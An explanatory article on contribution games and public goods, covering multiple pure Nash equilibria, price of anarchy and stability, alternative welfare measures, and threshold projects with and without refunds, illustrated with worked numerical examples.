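# Welfare and selection among multiple pure Nash equilibria in contribution games

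## Contribution games and where several equilibria come from

In a contribution game, each player chooses a costly contribution that also benefits other players. Examples include neighbours chipping in for a streetlight, allied countries spending on a common defence, and programmers writing free software. Economists have studied these games mainly to understand public goods. Under the orthodox definition in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a pure public good is equally available to everyone in a community, and an additional user costs nothing. For example, a streetlight lights the street for all households, whether or not they helped pay for it.

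Each contributor pays the full cost of their contribution but receives only part of the benefit, so players left to themselves tend to give too little. This is the free-rider problem. Many contribution games also have more than one stable outcome, and some of these are much better for the group than others. Two streets with identical residents, incomes and lamp prices may end up with one lit and the other dark, without anyone making a mistake. The theory therefore covers both how much a group can lose in this way and which outcome its members are likely to reach.

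### Payoffs, best responses and welfare

Write $x_i$ for the contribution of player $i$. In the games that matter here, the player's payoff has the form

$$u_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) = V_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) - c_i(x_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the value to player $i$ of the good that all the contributions produce together, and $c_i$ is the cost of the player's own contribution. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, take the value to be the same for everybody. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, lets it differ: his players are programmers and administrators whose effort makes a computer system more likely to work, and each has a personal stake in its working.

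A player's best response is the contribution that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others contribute. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses one contribution without randomising, and each choice is a best response to the other players' choices. No player can gain by changing alone, but two players may both gain by changing together.

Welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, and the optimum is the set of contributions that maximizes it. A unit of cost counts the same whoever bears it, so welfare is lower when a high-cost player does a job that a low-cost player could have done.

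### When there is only one equilibrium

The simplest contribution game is linear. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) analyses a version in which each of $N$ players either contributes a fixed amount $\alpha_i$ or keeps it. Each contribution is multiplied by $r_i$, and all $N$ players share the result equally. Contributing changes the player's own payoff by $\alpha_i(r_i/N - 1)$ whatever the others contribute, because the player receives a share of their contributions either way. So a player contributes if $r_i > N$, keeps the money if $r_i < N$, and is indifferent only if $r_i = N$.

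Suppose four players can each put in 10, and the total is doubled and split equally. A contribution of 10 brings its giver back 5, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and welfare is 0. If all four contributed, each would finish 10 ahead, for a welfare of 40.

In the smooth model that economists use most, a player's incentive to contribute depends on what the others contribute, yet there is only one equilibrium. Myatt and Wallace give a convenient form of it. The good is worth $F(X)$ to every player, where $X$ is the total contributed and each further unit adds less than the last, while each player's own cost rises more and more steeply. A player keeps contributing until the private marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, $F'(X) = c_i'(x_i)$. But an extra unit benefits all $n$ players, so the optimum requires $nF'(X) = c_i'(x_i)$, and equilibrium contributions fall short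 of it. This is a case of the Samuelson condition, under which the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost at the optimum. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for two people choosing the size of their shared flat.

Suppose a total contribution of $X$ is worth $3\ln(1+X)$ to each of two players, and contributing $x$ costs a player $x^2/2$. In equilibrium each player contributes 1 and welfare is about 5.59, compared with contributions of 1.5 and welfare of about 6.07 at the optimum. No other equilibrium can have a larger total, because a larger total would lower the marginal value of the good. Each player would then contribute less, which would make the total smaller, a contradiction.

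Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, established uniqueness for a much wider class of preferences. Their players divide an income between private consumption and gifts to the public good, and both are assumed to be normal, meaning that a richer person wants more of each. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, give an intuitive proof. They consider the gift each player would make in an equilibrium whose total is $G$. Normality implies that this gift shrinks as $G$ grows, so the players' gifts can add up to $G$ at only one value of $G$.

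The uniqueness argument fails without normality. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, draws a case with three equilibria, in which people want less of the public good as they grow richer. Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently judged the original proof of uniqueness incorrect, although the theorem was right. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) replied with a cleaner proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, and described the old one as "unduly opaque rather than wrong".

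The equilibrium is unique but inefficient, and the gap between equilibrium and optimal contributions widens as the number of players grows. In Varian's version, where identical players have constant unit costs, their total contribution stays the same however many of them there are, while the optimal total keeps rising.

### Four departures that create several equilibria

The benchmark assumes a technology in which every unit contributed provides a benefit, starting with the first, and does everyone the same good no matter who supplies it. Changing either feature can produce several equilibria.

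The first change is to require a minimum total contribution. In the numerical example with two players, suppose that any total below 3 produces nothing. If each gives 1.5, neither wants to give less, because the good would disappear, or more, because the marginal cost is 1.5 and the marginal benefit to the giver is 0.75. The optimum is therefore now an equilibrium. Both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because supplying all 3 alone costs 4.5 and the good is worth only about 4.16 to each player. Welfare is 6.07 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second. Without the minimum, the only equilibrium has welfare of 5.59.

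Myatt and Wallace state that, in general, identical players have both equilibria when each would contribute an equal share of the minimum but not the whole of it. If the minimum in the example were 2.5, one player would be willing to supply it alone (a cost of 3.13 for a value of 3.76), and the equilibrium with no contributions would no longer exist. Their everyday example is the quorum of an academic committee, where members have a reason to attend if they expect enough colleagues to turn up, but not if they expect an empty room. Uneven splits of the minimum can also be equilibria, so there can be more than these two.

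At the opposite extreme, a single contribution is enough. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the standard example, in which one volunteer secures the good for everyone and all lose if nobody volunteers. If the good is worth more to each player than the cost of volunteering, a game with $n$ players has exactly $n$ pure equilibria, each with a single volunteer (*The volunteer's dilemma*, Handbook of Game Theory). Having no volunteers is not an equilibrium, because any player would rather volunteer than go without the good. The players disagree about which equilibrium they prefer, because each wants someone else to volunteer.

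Much the same happens when players choose how much to give and only the largest contribution counts, a rule known as best shot. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's payoff is private consumption multiplied by the level of the public good. In one equilibrium player 1 gives 4 and player 2 gives nothing, for payoffs of 16 and 32; in the other the roles are reversed. Player 1 can avoid the worse role by transferring 4 units of income to player 2 beforehand. With incomes of 4 and 12, the only equilibrium has player 2 giving 6, and the payoffs are 24 and 36, so both are better off than when player 1 contributed. Varian had treated best shot as a game with one equilibrium, in which the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes the whole contribution. Cornes and Hartley show that this holds only if the players are different enough,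 and that either may end up as the contributor if they are similar.

Output may instead depend on the smallest contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave the weakest-link and best-shot rules their names in this literature, and illustrates the first with a chain for which each person supplies one link. The same rule applies when three farmers each build a stretch of a dyke. Each metre of height costs the builder 1, and each metre of the lowest stretch is worth 3 to every farmer, up to a height of 5. If all three stretches are 2 metres high, a farmer who builds higher pays more for no extra protection, and a farmer who builds lower saves 1 but loses 3 for every metre. So 2 metres is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is every other common height from 0 to 5. Welfare rises from 0 to 30 along this range, and all three farmers rank the equilibria the same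 way.

The continuum depends on the minimum being strict. Cornes and Hartley also study a softened version, in which low contributions count most but high ones still help a little. Under normality and a further condition on preferences, this version has a unique equilibrium, but contributions in it can be low. With five players, incomes of 12 and the same multiplicative payoff as before, the equilibrium approaches contributions of 2 each as the rule approaches the strict minimum, whereas the best equilibrium under the strict rule has everyone giving 6.

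The last change is to who benefits from a contribution. Suppose three households stand in a row, and a lamp costs 4 and lights its owner's house and the houses next door. Light is worth 10 to each household, and a second lamp adds nothing to a house that is already lit. If the middle household puts up a lamp, the other two have no reason to, and welfare is 26. If the two end households each put one up, the middle one has no reason to, and welfare is 22. Both arrangements are equilibria. An ordinary volunteer's dilemma has exactly one volunteer in every pure equilibrium, but here the number of lamps depends on the equilibrium.

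Local benefits do not always produce several equilibria. Allouch gives conditions under which equilibrium on a network remains unique, and *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) gives an exact test for uniqueness, which depends on how strongly neighbours' contributions substitute for one's own.

### The three-player project

This example combines a minimum number of contributors with a conflict over who pays. Players A, B and C each value a project at 10. It is a threshold project, meaning a public good that appears only if contributions, or contributors, reach a fixed minimum, which here is two contributors. Contributing costs A 2, B 4 and C 7, with no refund if the project fails. Each player either contributes or doesn't, so there are eight possible outcomes.

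| Contributors | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C | Welfare | Pure Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A alone | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| B alone | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | No |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 | No |
| A and B | 8 | 6 | 10 | 24 | Yes |
| A and C | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 | Yes |
| B and C | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 | Yes |
| All three | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | No |

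The game has four pure Nash equilibria, one in which nobody contributes and three in which exactly two players do. When nobody contributes, a player who starts alone pays and gets nothing. When two players contribute, A gets 8 as a contributor, B gets 6 and C gets 3, and either contributor would get 0 by withdrawing. The third player gets 10, and joining would reduce this to 8 for A, 6 for B or 3 for C. The other four outcomes are not equilibria, because a lone contributor does better to stop, and when all three contribute, any one of them can withdraw and still keep the project.

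In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal analyse games of this type, with fixed contributions and a required number of contributors, and find that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to contribute. In the three-player project the efficient number is two. Two players contribute in three of the four equilibria, but only one of those three has the efficient pair.

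The other equilibria thus fall short of the best one, which has a welfare of 24, in two different ways. The equilibrium without contributors is a coordination failure. Nobody provides the worthwhile good because no player can profitably start alone, and the group loses 24 in welfare. Every player prefers each of the other three equilibria to this one, so any two players who could make a binding agreement to contribute together would do so.

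The equilibria in which A and C, or B and C, contribute are cases of cost misallocation. The project goes ahead, but C contributes when a player with a lower cost could, so the group loses 3 or 5 respectively. Agreement is harder to reach here. Moving from B and C to A and B would save C 7 but cost A 2, so A would refuse unless C offered compensation. A payment of 3 from C to A would leave both better off than before, but the game doesn't include such payments. Each player most prefers the equilibrium in which the other two contribute.

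Coordination failure and misallocation can each occur alone if the number of contributors the project needs changes. If it needs only one, the game is a volunteer's dilemma with equilibria worth 28, 26 and 23, depending on whether A, B or C volunteers, and the only problem is misallocation. If it needs all three, the equilibria are that everybody contributes, worth 17, and that nobody does, worth 0. The only problem is then coordination failure, since there is no choice about who contributes.

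Effort can also fall to the higher-cost player when the equilibrium is unique. In Varian's game, where reliability depends on total effort and unit costs are constant, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort. Suppose player 1 values the system at 2 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while player 2 values it at 12 and pays 3. The ratios are 2 and 4, so in the only equilibrium player 2 supplies all the effort, at three times player 1's cost.

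## Price of anarchy, price of stability and other measures of welfare loss

The three-player project loses 3, 5 or 24 in welfare when its players settle on anything but the best equilibrium. Such differences are hard to compare with losses in a game with more players or a bigger project, so most theorists divide instead of subtracting. Write $W(s)$ for welfare when the players choose the contributions $s$, $W^*$ for welfare at the optimum, and $NE(G)$ for the set of pure Nash equilibria of a game $G$. The price of anarchy compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best:

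$$\mathrm{PoA}(G)=\frac{W^*}{\min_{s\in NE(G)}W(s)},\qquad \mathrm{PoS}(G)=\frac{W^*}{\max_{s\in NE(G)}W(s)}.$$

A value of 1 means no welfare is lost. The two ratios are equal when a game has only one equilibrium. In the smooth two-player example, where equilibrium welfare is 5.59 and the optimum is 6.07, both are about 1.09.

Theorists also define these ratios for whole classes of games. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, define the price of anarchy of a class as the supremum of its games' prices of anarchy, or the smallest number that none of these values exceeds. The price of stability of a class is likewise the supremum of its games' prices of stability, each of which is based on the game's best equilibrium.

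The price of anarchy for a class of games can be well above that of a typical game in the class. Suppose C's cost $c$ in the three-player project can be anything from 4 to 10, and leave out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. In the worst remaining equilibrium, B and C contribute and welfare is $26-c$, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is $24/(26-c)$. This ratio is 1.26 at the original cost of 7 and rises to 1.5 at a cost of 10, where C is indifferent between contributing and not. Worst cases often depend on such indifference. In congestion games, players choose among shared resources that cost more as more players use them. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, point out that the standard worst cases for these games also depend on players being exactly indifferent. They prove that under natural learning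 rules almost no starting point leads to these equilibria.

When players maximize payoffs, as here, authors define the ratio differently. Rahn and Schäfer divide optimal welfare by equilibrium welfare. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, do the reverse, so their ratio is at most 1 and a lower ratio means a greater loss. When players minimize costs, everyone divides equilibrium cost by optimal cost, and a higher ratio means a greater loss.

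### Where the ratios came from

Both ratios come from computer science research on networks without a central controller. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) considered agents who each send traffic over one of several parallel links, where delay grows with load. They proposed measuring such a system by the ratio of its worst Nash equilibrium to the optimum. Theorists already had ratios for the loss from lacking information and from limited computing power, and this one measures the loss from lacking coordination.

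Suppose two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If they use different links, the busiest link carries 1, which is optimal. It is also a mixed Nash equilibrium for each agent to choose a link by tossing a coin. They then choose the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busiest link is 1.5, which is 3/2 of the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this ratio never exceeds 3/2 with two identical links, however many agents there are. If only pure equilibria were considered, the ratio in this example would be 1, so the price of anarchy depends on the kind of equilibrium used.

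The price of anarchy also depends on the objective, which was originally the expected load on the busiest link rather than the sum of the agents' delays. The choice makes a large difference when there are many links. With $m$ identical links, no agent's expected delay at an equilibrium exceeds $2-1/m$ times the optimum, but the ratio for the busiest link's expected load grows without limit as $m$ increases.

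Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first called their measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the two adopted it in the journal version of their paper (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

Andreas Schulz and Nicolas Stier-Moses returned to the earlier comparison of the optimum with the best equilibrium in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks* (2003), which studies drivers on roads with limited capacity. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2003) shows why the best equilibrium is more informative than the worst when roads have capacities. In its example, one unit of traffic can split over two good routes, for a total travel time of 3/2. This split is both optimal and an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, half the traffic takes a short route that uses up the capacity of both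 good ones, and the rest has to take a road with a travel time of $M$. The total is then $(M+1)/2$, so the price of anarchy, a cost ratio here, is $(M+1)/3$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, however, the best equilibrium takes at most 4/3 of the optimal time, the same bound as for roads without capacity limits.

*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues and first presented in 2004, gave the "price of stability" its name. It had earlier been called the "optimistic price of anarchy". The players in the paper are contributors of a sort, since each needs a connection and all users of a link split its cost equally. Suppose $k$ players need to get from one point to another, and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs $k$. If all of them use the expensive link, each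 pays 1, and a player who switches alone also pays 1, so this is an equilibrium, and it costs $k$ times the optimum. Everybody using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is $k$ and the price of stability is 1.

### What each ratio is for

A low price of anarchy guarantees that every equilibrium is nearly optimal, so the players need no guidance and a planner would gain little by taking control. Anshelevich and colleagues consider the price of anarchy best suited to situations with no protocol between the players. In most networks, however, a protocol proposes a solution and each user accepts it or defects. A designer who can make such a proposal will pick the best equilibrium, and the price of stability measures how far that equilibrium falls short of the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos add that the price of stability suits pure equilibria best, because a randomized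 equilibrium may produce outcomes that are not equilibria, which makes it unclear what is being proposed.

Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt (2023), in *When Effort May Fail*, study people who divide their effort among joint projects, and use the two ratios to decide whether and how to intervene. If the price of anarchy is close to 1, any equilibrium is good enough. If it is high but the price of stability is close to 1, somebody should recommend an efficient equilibrium. If even the price of stability is high, recommending an equilibrium isn't enough, and the game itself has to change, for instance through subsidies.

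The earlier examples include all of these situations. The smooth two-player game loses about 8 percent of its attainable welfare, with or without advice. Requiring contributions to total at least 3 lowers the price of stability from 1.09 to 1 and makes the price of anarchy infinite, so advice becomes valuable. Now suppose the costs in the three-player project were 2, 12 and 15. A and B could still create a welfare of $30-14=16$, but neither B nor C would pay more than 10 for the project, so the only equilibrium has no contributors and the price of stability is infinite. Giving B a subsidy of just over 2 would make it an equilibrium for A and B to contribute.

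Even when nobody wants to depart from a recommendation, it works only if the players trust each other to follow it. If an adviser tells A and B to contribute and only B does, B loses 4. The price of anarchy has a similar limit. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, notes that bounds on it are meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium. In the three-player project, if A contributes alone in the mistaken belief that B will too, welfare is −2, which is worse than in any equilibrium.

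### The ratios in the three-player project

The optimum, in which A and B contribute, is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is $24/24=1$. The equilibrium without contributors has welfare 0, which makes the price of anarchy 24/0. Roughgarden and Tardos interpret a positive number divided by zero as infinity, and zero divided by zero as 1. The project's price of anarchy is therefore infinite.

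An infinite ratio correctly describes an equilibrium that yields nothing, but it hides how inefficient the other equilibria are. The ratio would still be infinite if C's cost were 4 instead of 7, although the misallocation would then be much smaller. It is often more useful to also give the ratio for the equilibria that provide the good. In the worst of these, B and C contribute, and the ratio is $24/19$, or about 1.26.

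Leaving out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes is justified because any two players would gain by starting to contribute together, whereas no group can improve on the other three equilibria for all its members. Therefore, 1.26 is also the price of anarchy restricted to equilibria that resist group deviations. This figure applies when players can make agreements, and the infinite one applies when they can't.

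### Moving the zero point

Suppose each player now also has an endowment of 10, which counts in the payoffs, while the costs and the value of the project stay the same. The endowment adds 10 to a player's payoff from every action, so the best responses and equilibria do not change. But welfare is now 54 at the optimum and 30 in the worst equilibrium, so the price of anarchy falls from infinity to $54/30=1.8$. The ratio among equilibria that provide the project also falls, from 1.26 to $54/49$, about 1.10. With endowments of 100, the price of anarchy would be $324/300=1.08$.

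In the linear game with four players, welfare is 0 at the only equilibrium and 40 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both infinite. If welfare also includes the 10 that each player starts with, it is 40 at the equilibrium and 80 at the optimum, and both prices are 2.

The zero point can also make the ratio meaningless. Suppose all three players in the project pay an unavoidable fee of 5. Optimal welfare is then 9, welfare without contributors is −15, and their ratio is −0.6. For this reason, Roughgarden and Tardos allow only objectives that can't be negative. Without such fees, welfare in a contribution game is nonnegative at every equilibrium if the good is never harmful, because any player can get at least 0 by giving nothing.

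Piliouras and colleagues object to the price of anarchy on these grounds, and their examples show that bounds for whole classes of games also depend on the zero point. If each resource in a congestion game has cost $ax+b$, where $x$ is the number of users and $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative, no equilibrium costs more than 5/2 times the optimum. The condition on $b$ excludes ordinary cases, such as a machine that needs 1 second for the first job and 2 for every later one. It takes $2x-1$ seconds for $x$ jobs, which is always positive although $b$ is −1.

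Without the condition, the bound disappears. In one of their games, two players each choose between two options. If they choose the same option, each has a cost of $w+1$. If they choose differently, each has a cost of $w$ in one of the two possible outcomes and 1 in the other. Both of these outcomes are equilibria, since a player who switches alone faces a cost of $w+1$. With $w=100$, the worse equilibrium costs 100 times the optimum. Adding a fixed charge of 1,000 to each player's cost in every outcome leaves their incentives unchanged but lowers the ratio to $2200/2002$, or about 1.10. Averaging over equilibria according to how often learning players would reach them doesn't remove the problem, as Piliouras and colleagues also prove, because the average is still divided by an optimum that depends on the zero point.

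This is less of a problem when total payoffs matter in themselves. If the three players have only their payoffs of 10 to 20 to live on, it is informative that the optimum leaves them 1.8 times as rich as the worst equilibrium. But 1.8 is a poor measure of how well they did with the project, and it can't be compared with a ratio from a study that left endowments out.

### Counting costs instead of welfare

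The ratio also depends on whether it is computed from welfare or cost. A and B spend 6 when they provide the project, whereas B and C spend 11. The cost ratio is therefore $11/6$, or about 1.83, while the welfare ratio for the same two outcomes is 1.26. Both ratios reflect the same waste of 5. The cost ratio is larger because it compares that waste with spending alone, while the welfare ratio compares it with a total that includes the value of the project.

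Whether the welfare ratio or the cost ratio is higher depends on how valuable the project is. If it were worth 100 to each player, the same four equilibria would remain, the welfare ratio would be $294/289$, or about 1.02, and the cost ratio would still be 1.83. Measuring inefficiency by cost will therefore tend to give a larger figure than measuring it by welfare, particularly for very valuable goods.

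Looking only at costs also gives the wrong answer on whether to provide the good. A planner who minimized spending would choose the outcome where nobody contributes, which costs 0. The cost ratio makes sense when the good has to be provided, as in the network games of Anshelevich and colleagues, where every player must have a connection. Otherwise one has to count the lost value as a cost. Going without the project then costs the three players 30, and the price of anarchy becomes $30/6=5$, a third finite value for a game whose welfare ratio is infinite.

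### When the optimum is zero

Ratios behave worst when the best attainable welfare is zero or close to it. If the players' costs remain 2, 4 and 7 and the project is worth $v=1.99$ to each of them, the three valuations add up to 5.97, less than the 6 that A and B would have to spend. Doing nothing is then both the optimum and the only equilibrium, so the ratio is 0/0. By convention, both prices are 1.

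At $v=2.01$ the optimum is for A and B to contribute, which gives a welfare of 0.03. B would have to pay 4 for a project worth only 2.01 to B, so doing nothing is still the only equilibrium, and both prices are now infinite. A change of 0.02 in the project's value has moved both prices from their best possible value to their worst, although the players behave as before and lose only 0.03.

Cost ratios have the same weakness when the optimum costs nothing. If A and B could contribute for free and C at a cost of 0.01, an equilibrium in which A and C provided the project would have an infinite cost ratio but a welfare ratio of about 1.0003.

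### The absolute loss and the share of the attainable gain

The simplest alternative is the absolute loss, $W^*-W(s)$. Endowments and fees cancel out, and measuring welfare or cost gives the same loss as long as the good is provided. In the example above, the absolute loss is 0.03, which describes the situation fairly. But the absolute loss depends on the currency and grows with the size of the game. A town that reaches 2,300 of a possible 2,400 loses 100, four times as much as the three players lose when they provide nothing, even though the town achieves about 96% of the possible welfare.

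A second alternative is the share of the attainable gain over no contribution that the players secure:

$$\text{share}(s)=\frac{W(s)-W(0)}{W^*-W(0)},$$

where $W(0)$ is welfare when nobody contributes. A constant added to anybody's payoff drops out of both differences, and a change of currency cancels in the division. The table compares the measures for the four equilibria of the project.

| Contributors | Welfare | Optimum ÷ welfare | The same with endowments of 10 | Absolute loss | Share of attainable gain |
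|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 21 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 3 | 0.875 |
| B and C | 19 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Nobody | 0 | infinite | 1.8 | 24 | 0 |

If payoffs are written so that welfare is 0 when nobody contributes, the share is the reciprocal of the optimum ratio, so the project's infinite price of anarchy and its share of 0 are the same finding. The share has the advantage of not changing when the payoffs are written differently.

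The share of the possible welfare gain that an equilibrium achieves also has drawbacks as a measure. It is 0 for every equilibrium without contributions, whether the group has missed a gain of 0.03 or of 24 million. It is undefined when no contribution can raise welfare, because the denominator is then 0. And it depends on taking no contribution as the baseline, which isn't always the obvious choice.

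Piliouras and colleagues prefer to measure each player's payoff against a safety level, the amount the player can guarantee whatever the others do. They subtract the safety level from the payoff, without dividing. In the three-player project, everyone's safety level is 0, so the baseline is the same as before. In the volunteer's dilemma version, where one contributor is enough, a player can always secure the project alone, and the safety levels are 8 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. If C volunteers, welfare is 23 out of a possible 28. That is 82 percent of the attainable gain over no contribution, but only 6 out of 11, or 55 percent, of the attainable gain over the guaranteed total of 17. C gets only its safety level of 3.

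Comparing outcomes with players' safety levels can show problems that a good ratio can miss. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the standard bounds for simple load-balancing games allow outcomes in which every player does much worse than their own safety level. But this comparison alone does not show how much more the group could have achieved.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) propose a similar remedy in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, using a traffic model in which all drivers must cross the same access road before choosing a route. Lengthening that road adds the same time to every trip and changes nobody's route, but it pushes the usual cost ratio towards 1. They therefore measure each driver's saving relative to the cost at which that driver would stay at home, and divide the optimal total saving by the total saving at the worst equilibrium. In a contribution game, staying at home corresponds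 to going without the good.

### Objections to adding up payoffs

All these measures depend on adding the payoffs of different people, which game theory itself does not require. A player's payoffs usually represent that player's preferences, including preferences over gambles, and multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences they represent. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example in which tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8.

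The effect is larger in the three-player project. Tripling C's payoffs raises the ratio among equilibria that provide the project from 1.26 to $44/25=1.76$. Multiplying A's payoffs by 4 changes the optimum. Welfare is 48 when A and B contribute and 49 when B and C do, so the pair that was originally the most expensive is now the best, because A doesn't contribute. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, since it removes added constants but not multiplicative factors.

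One reply is that contributions are often in money or hours, and the value of the good can be stated in the same unit. Shilov and colleagues (2025) accept such a common unit as a sufficient basis for the sum. But a common unit also allows other rules. A planner who cares about inequality can give more weight to players who gain little, or in the extreme case look only at the smallest gain. Adding up money also relies on the ethical judgement that a unit is worth the same to everybody, which is doubtful if C is much poorer than A.

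Another reply is to give up the sum. If the players' units can't be compared at all, the natural rule under standard axioms is to multiply the players' gains over the baseline, or equivalently to take their geometric mean. This is known as Nash welfare. Tripling C's payoffs triples C's gain in every outcome, and the factor cancels when one outcome is divided by another. Here are the results for the project:

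| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody | Best ÷ worst, project provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 24 | 21 | 19 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Geometric mean of gains | 7.83 | 6.21 | 5.65 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Smallest gain | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

All three rules favour A and B, so the choice of rule affects the size of the loss but not which equilibrium is best. Similarly, Shilov, He and colleagues found that identical road tolls in a model of Zurich received substantially different efficiency ratings under different assumptions about comparability. Nash welfare also has drawbacks. It is zero if any player gains nothing, however much the others gain, and it gives a player who badly needs the good no more weight than one who hardly cares about it.

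Another criticism is that the sum ignores how costs and payoffs are divided among the players. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (Amar, 2026) analyses two travellers who do best to take different routes, which leaves one with a cost of 4 and the other with a cost of 5. Each of the two ways of assigning the routes is an equilibrium with the minimum total cost of 9. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore both 1, but each traveller prefers the equilibrium in which their own cost is 4. In the three-player project, the efficient equilibrium gives the largest payoff, 10, to C, who contributes nothing, and the smallest to B.

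The usual defence of comparing outcomes by total welfare is that efficiency and fairness are separate questions, and that side payments can settle fairness. This is convincing if the payments actually happen, because the three players can then split the 24 any way they like, and no other outcome gives them as much to split. Without the payments, a higher total can leave somebody worse off, as Amar also notes, and that person has no reason to accept it.

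The most cautious approach is to use only the Pareto ranking instead of a numerical measure of welfare. Under this ranking, one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Roughgarden and Tardos recommend this approach when payoffs only express preferences. In the project, the Pareto ranking is enough to show that the coordination failure is inefficient, without comparing one person's gains with another's.

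The Pareto ranking doesn't capture cost misallocation, because any move between two equilibria that provide the project hurts the player who has to start contributing. Ranking a welfare of 24 above 19 requires treating C's cost of 7 and A's cost of 2 as being on the same scale. If the players can pay each other, their own preferences justify this, because they could then turn any outcome worth less than 24 into one that all three prefer. Without payments, it remains a judgement by whoever adds up the payoffs.

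## Projects that need a minimum total contribution

In the three-player project, each player contributes a fixed amount or nothing, and contributors lose their money if the project fails. Most later work on threshold projects starts from two models that vary these rules. Palfrey and Rosenthal keep the fixed contribution and compare the game with and without a refund. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let players give any amount, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short.

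### Fixed contributions with and without a refund

Suppose a project needs $k$ contributors out of $n$ players, where $2 \le k < n$, and contributing costs each player less than the project is worth to them. Without a refund, a pure equilibrium has either exactly $k$ contributors or none, for the same reasons as in the three-player project. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* gives the example of a boss who emails the office asking for exactly two union representatives. Volunteering makes sense only for an employee who expects exactly one colleague to volunteer.

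Palfrey and Rosenthal find that a refund preserves all these pure equilibria and can add more. If fewer than $k-1$ players contribute, no single player can complete the project by joining, and the contributors have no reason to withdraw because they get their money back. With five players and a minimum of three, the 11 pure equilibria without a refund are the ten possible trios of contributors and the outcome with no contributors. A refund adds the five outcomes in which one player contributes alone. An outcome with two contributors is still not an equilibrium, because a third player would gain by completing the project. The new equilibria all have a welfare of 0, so the refund changes neither the price of anarchy nor the price of stability.

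In the three-player project a refund adds no equilibria, because the project needs only two contributors. But it weakens the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Without a refund, a player who contributes alone loses 2, 4 or 7, so everybody strictly prefers not to contribute if nobody else does. With a refund, a player who contributes alone loses nothing. Suppose that nobody intends to contribute, but each player does so by mistake with a small probability $e$. If A contributes deliberately, A gains 8 when exactly one of the others errs (probability about $2e$) and wastes 2 only when both err (probability $e^2$). A therefore does better to contribute when $e$ is small, and similar calculations apply to B and C. Game theorists call an equilibrium trembling-hand perfect if each player's choice is a best response to at least one pattern of independent, increasingly rare mistakes by the others.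 With a refund, the equilibrium without contributors is not trembling-hand perfect.

### Any amount, with a refund

Bagnoli and Lipman's example is a streetlight. Suppose it costs 12 and is worth $v_1=10$ to player 1, $v_2=6$ to player 2 and $v_3=4$ to player 3. Each player $i$ chooses a payment $x_i$. If the payments add up to 12 or more, a collector buys the light and keeps any excess, and player $i$ gets $v_i - x_i$. Otherwise the collector returns the money and everybody gets 0. Buying the light is optimal and gives a welfare of $20-12=8$.

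Any split in which the payments add up to exactly 12 and nobody pays more than their value is an equilibrium. A player who paid less would lose the light and get 0, which is no better, and a player who paid more would get nothing extra. If the total is above 12, any contributor can save money by paying a little less. Here are some of the equilibria, with the geometric mean of the players' gains as a second measure of welfare.

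| Payments | Payoffs | Sum of payoffs | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0 | 0, 4, 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 2.52 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

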